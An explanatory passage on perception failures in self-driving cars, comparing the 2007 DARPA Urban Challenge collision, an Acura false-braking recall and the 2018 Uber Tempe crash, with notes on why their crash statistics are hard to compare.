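The 2007 collision proves that perception systems can miss vehicles and detect phantom obstacles without deep learning. The Acura recall shows that false braking had reached production cars by 2013, probably also without deep learning. The Tempe crash is weaker evidence about older methods because the car's software mixed learned and hand-written parts, but it shows how a hand-written rule can make a classifier's mistakes much more dangerous.

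The 2007 race had only two collisions between robots, too few for a reliable comparison of how often the different systems crashed. Each of the eleven cars was supposed to drive 60 miles, so together they covered at most 660 miles. That distance would give one such collision per 330 miles, but if collisions occur independently at a constant rate, the 95 percent interval runs from about one in 90 miles to one in 2,700.

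Uber's test cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles, before the fatal crash. Between September 2016 and March 2018, the company recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode across all its test locations. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car.

The crash rates per mile of Uber's cars and the 2007 robots are not comparable because they drove in very different conditions, so Uber's much lower rate doesn't show that its software was safer. The robots had to deal with each other's strange behaviour, such as reversing in an empty junction. Uber's cars drove mostly among human drivers, who often made up for odd behaviour, and had operators who could take over. When a takeover prevented a crash, the perception error behind it didn't appear in the crash statistics. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided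 the Tempe crash or made it less severe. The software would still have made the same errors, but perhaps nobody would have investigated them.

The Acura recall documents give the number of cars, but not the miles driven or the number of false alarms. Most unnecessary braking causes no collision, and many drivers may never have reported it. Recalls also concern faults that a manufacturer can describe and repair. For example, a company can update its software to prevent unnecessary braking near metal guardrails, but it is harder to issue a recall for scattered errors with no common trigger.

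Accident recordings are more useful for comparing methods when researchers run different software on them. Fletcher and colleagues did this on a small scale by running a vehicle-recognition program on Talos's camera images from 2007. It detected Skynet and the car following it in only a fraction of the images, and it also falsely detected vehicles among trees and background clutter. They suggest that combining such a program with the rules for moving obstacles is promising. Even perfect recognition would not have shown that Skynet was about to drive off, since a parked car and a waiting one can look the same.
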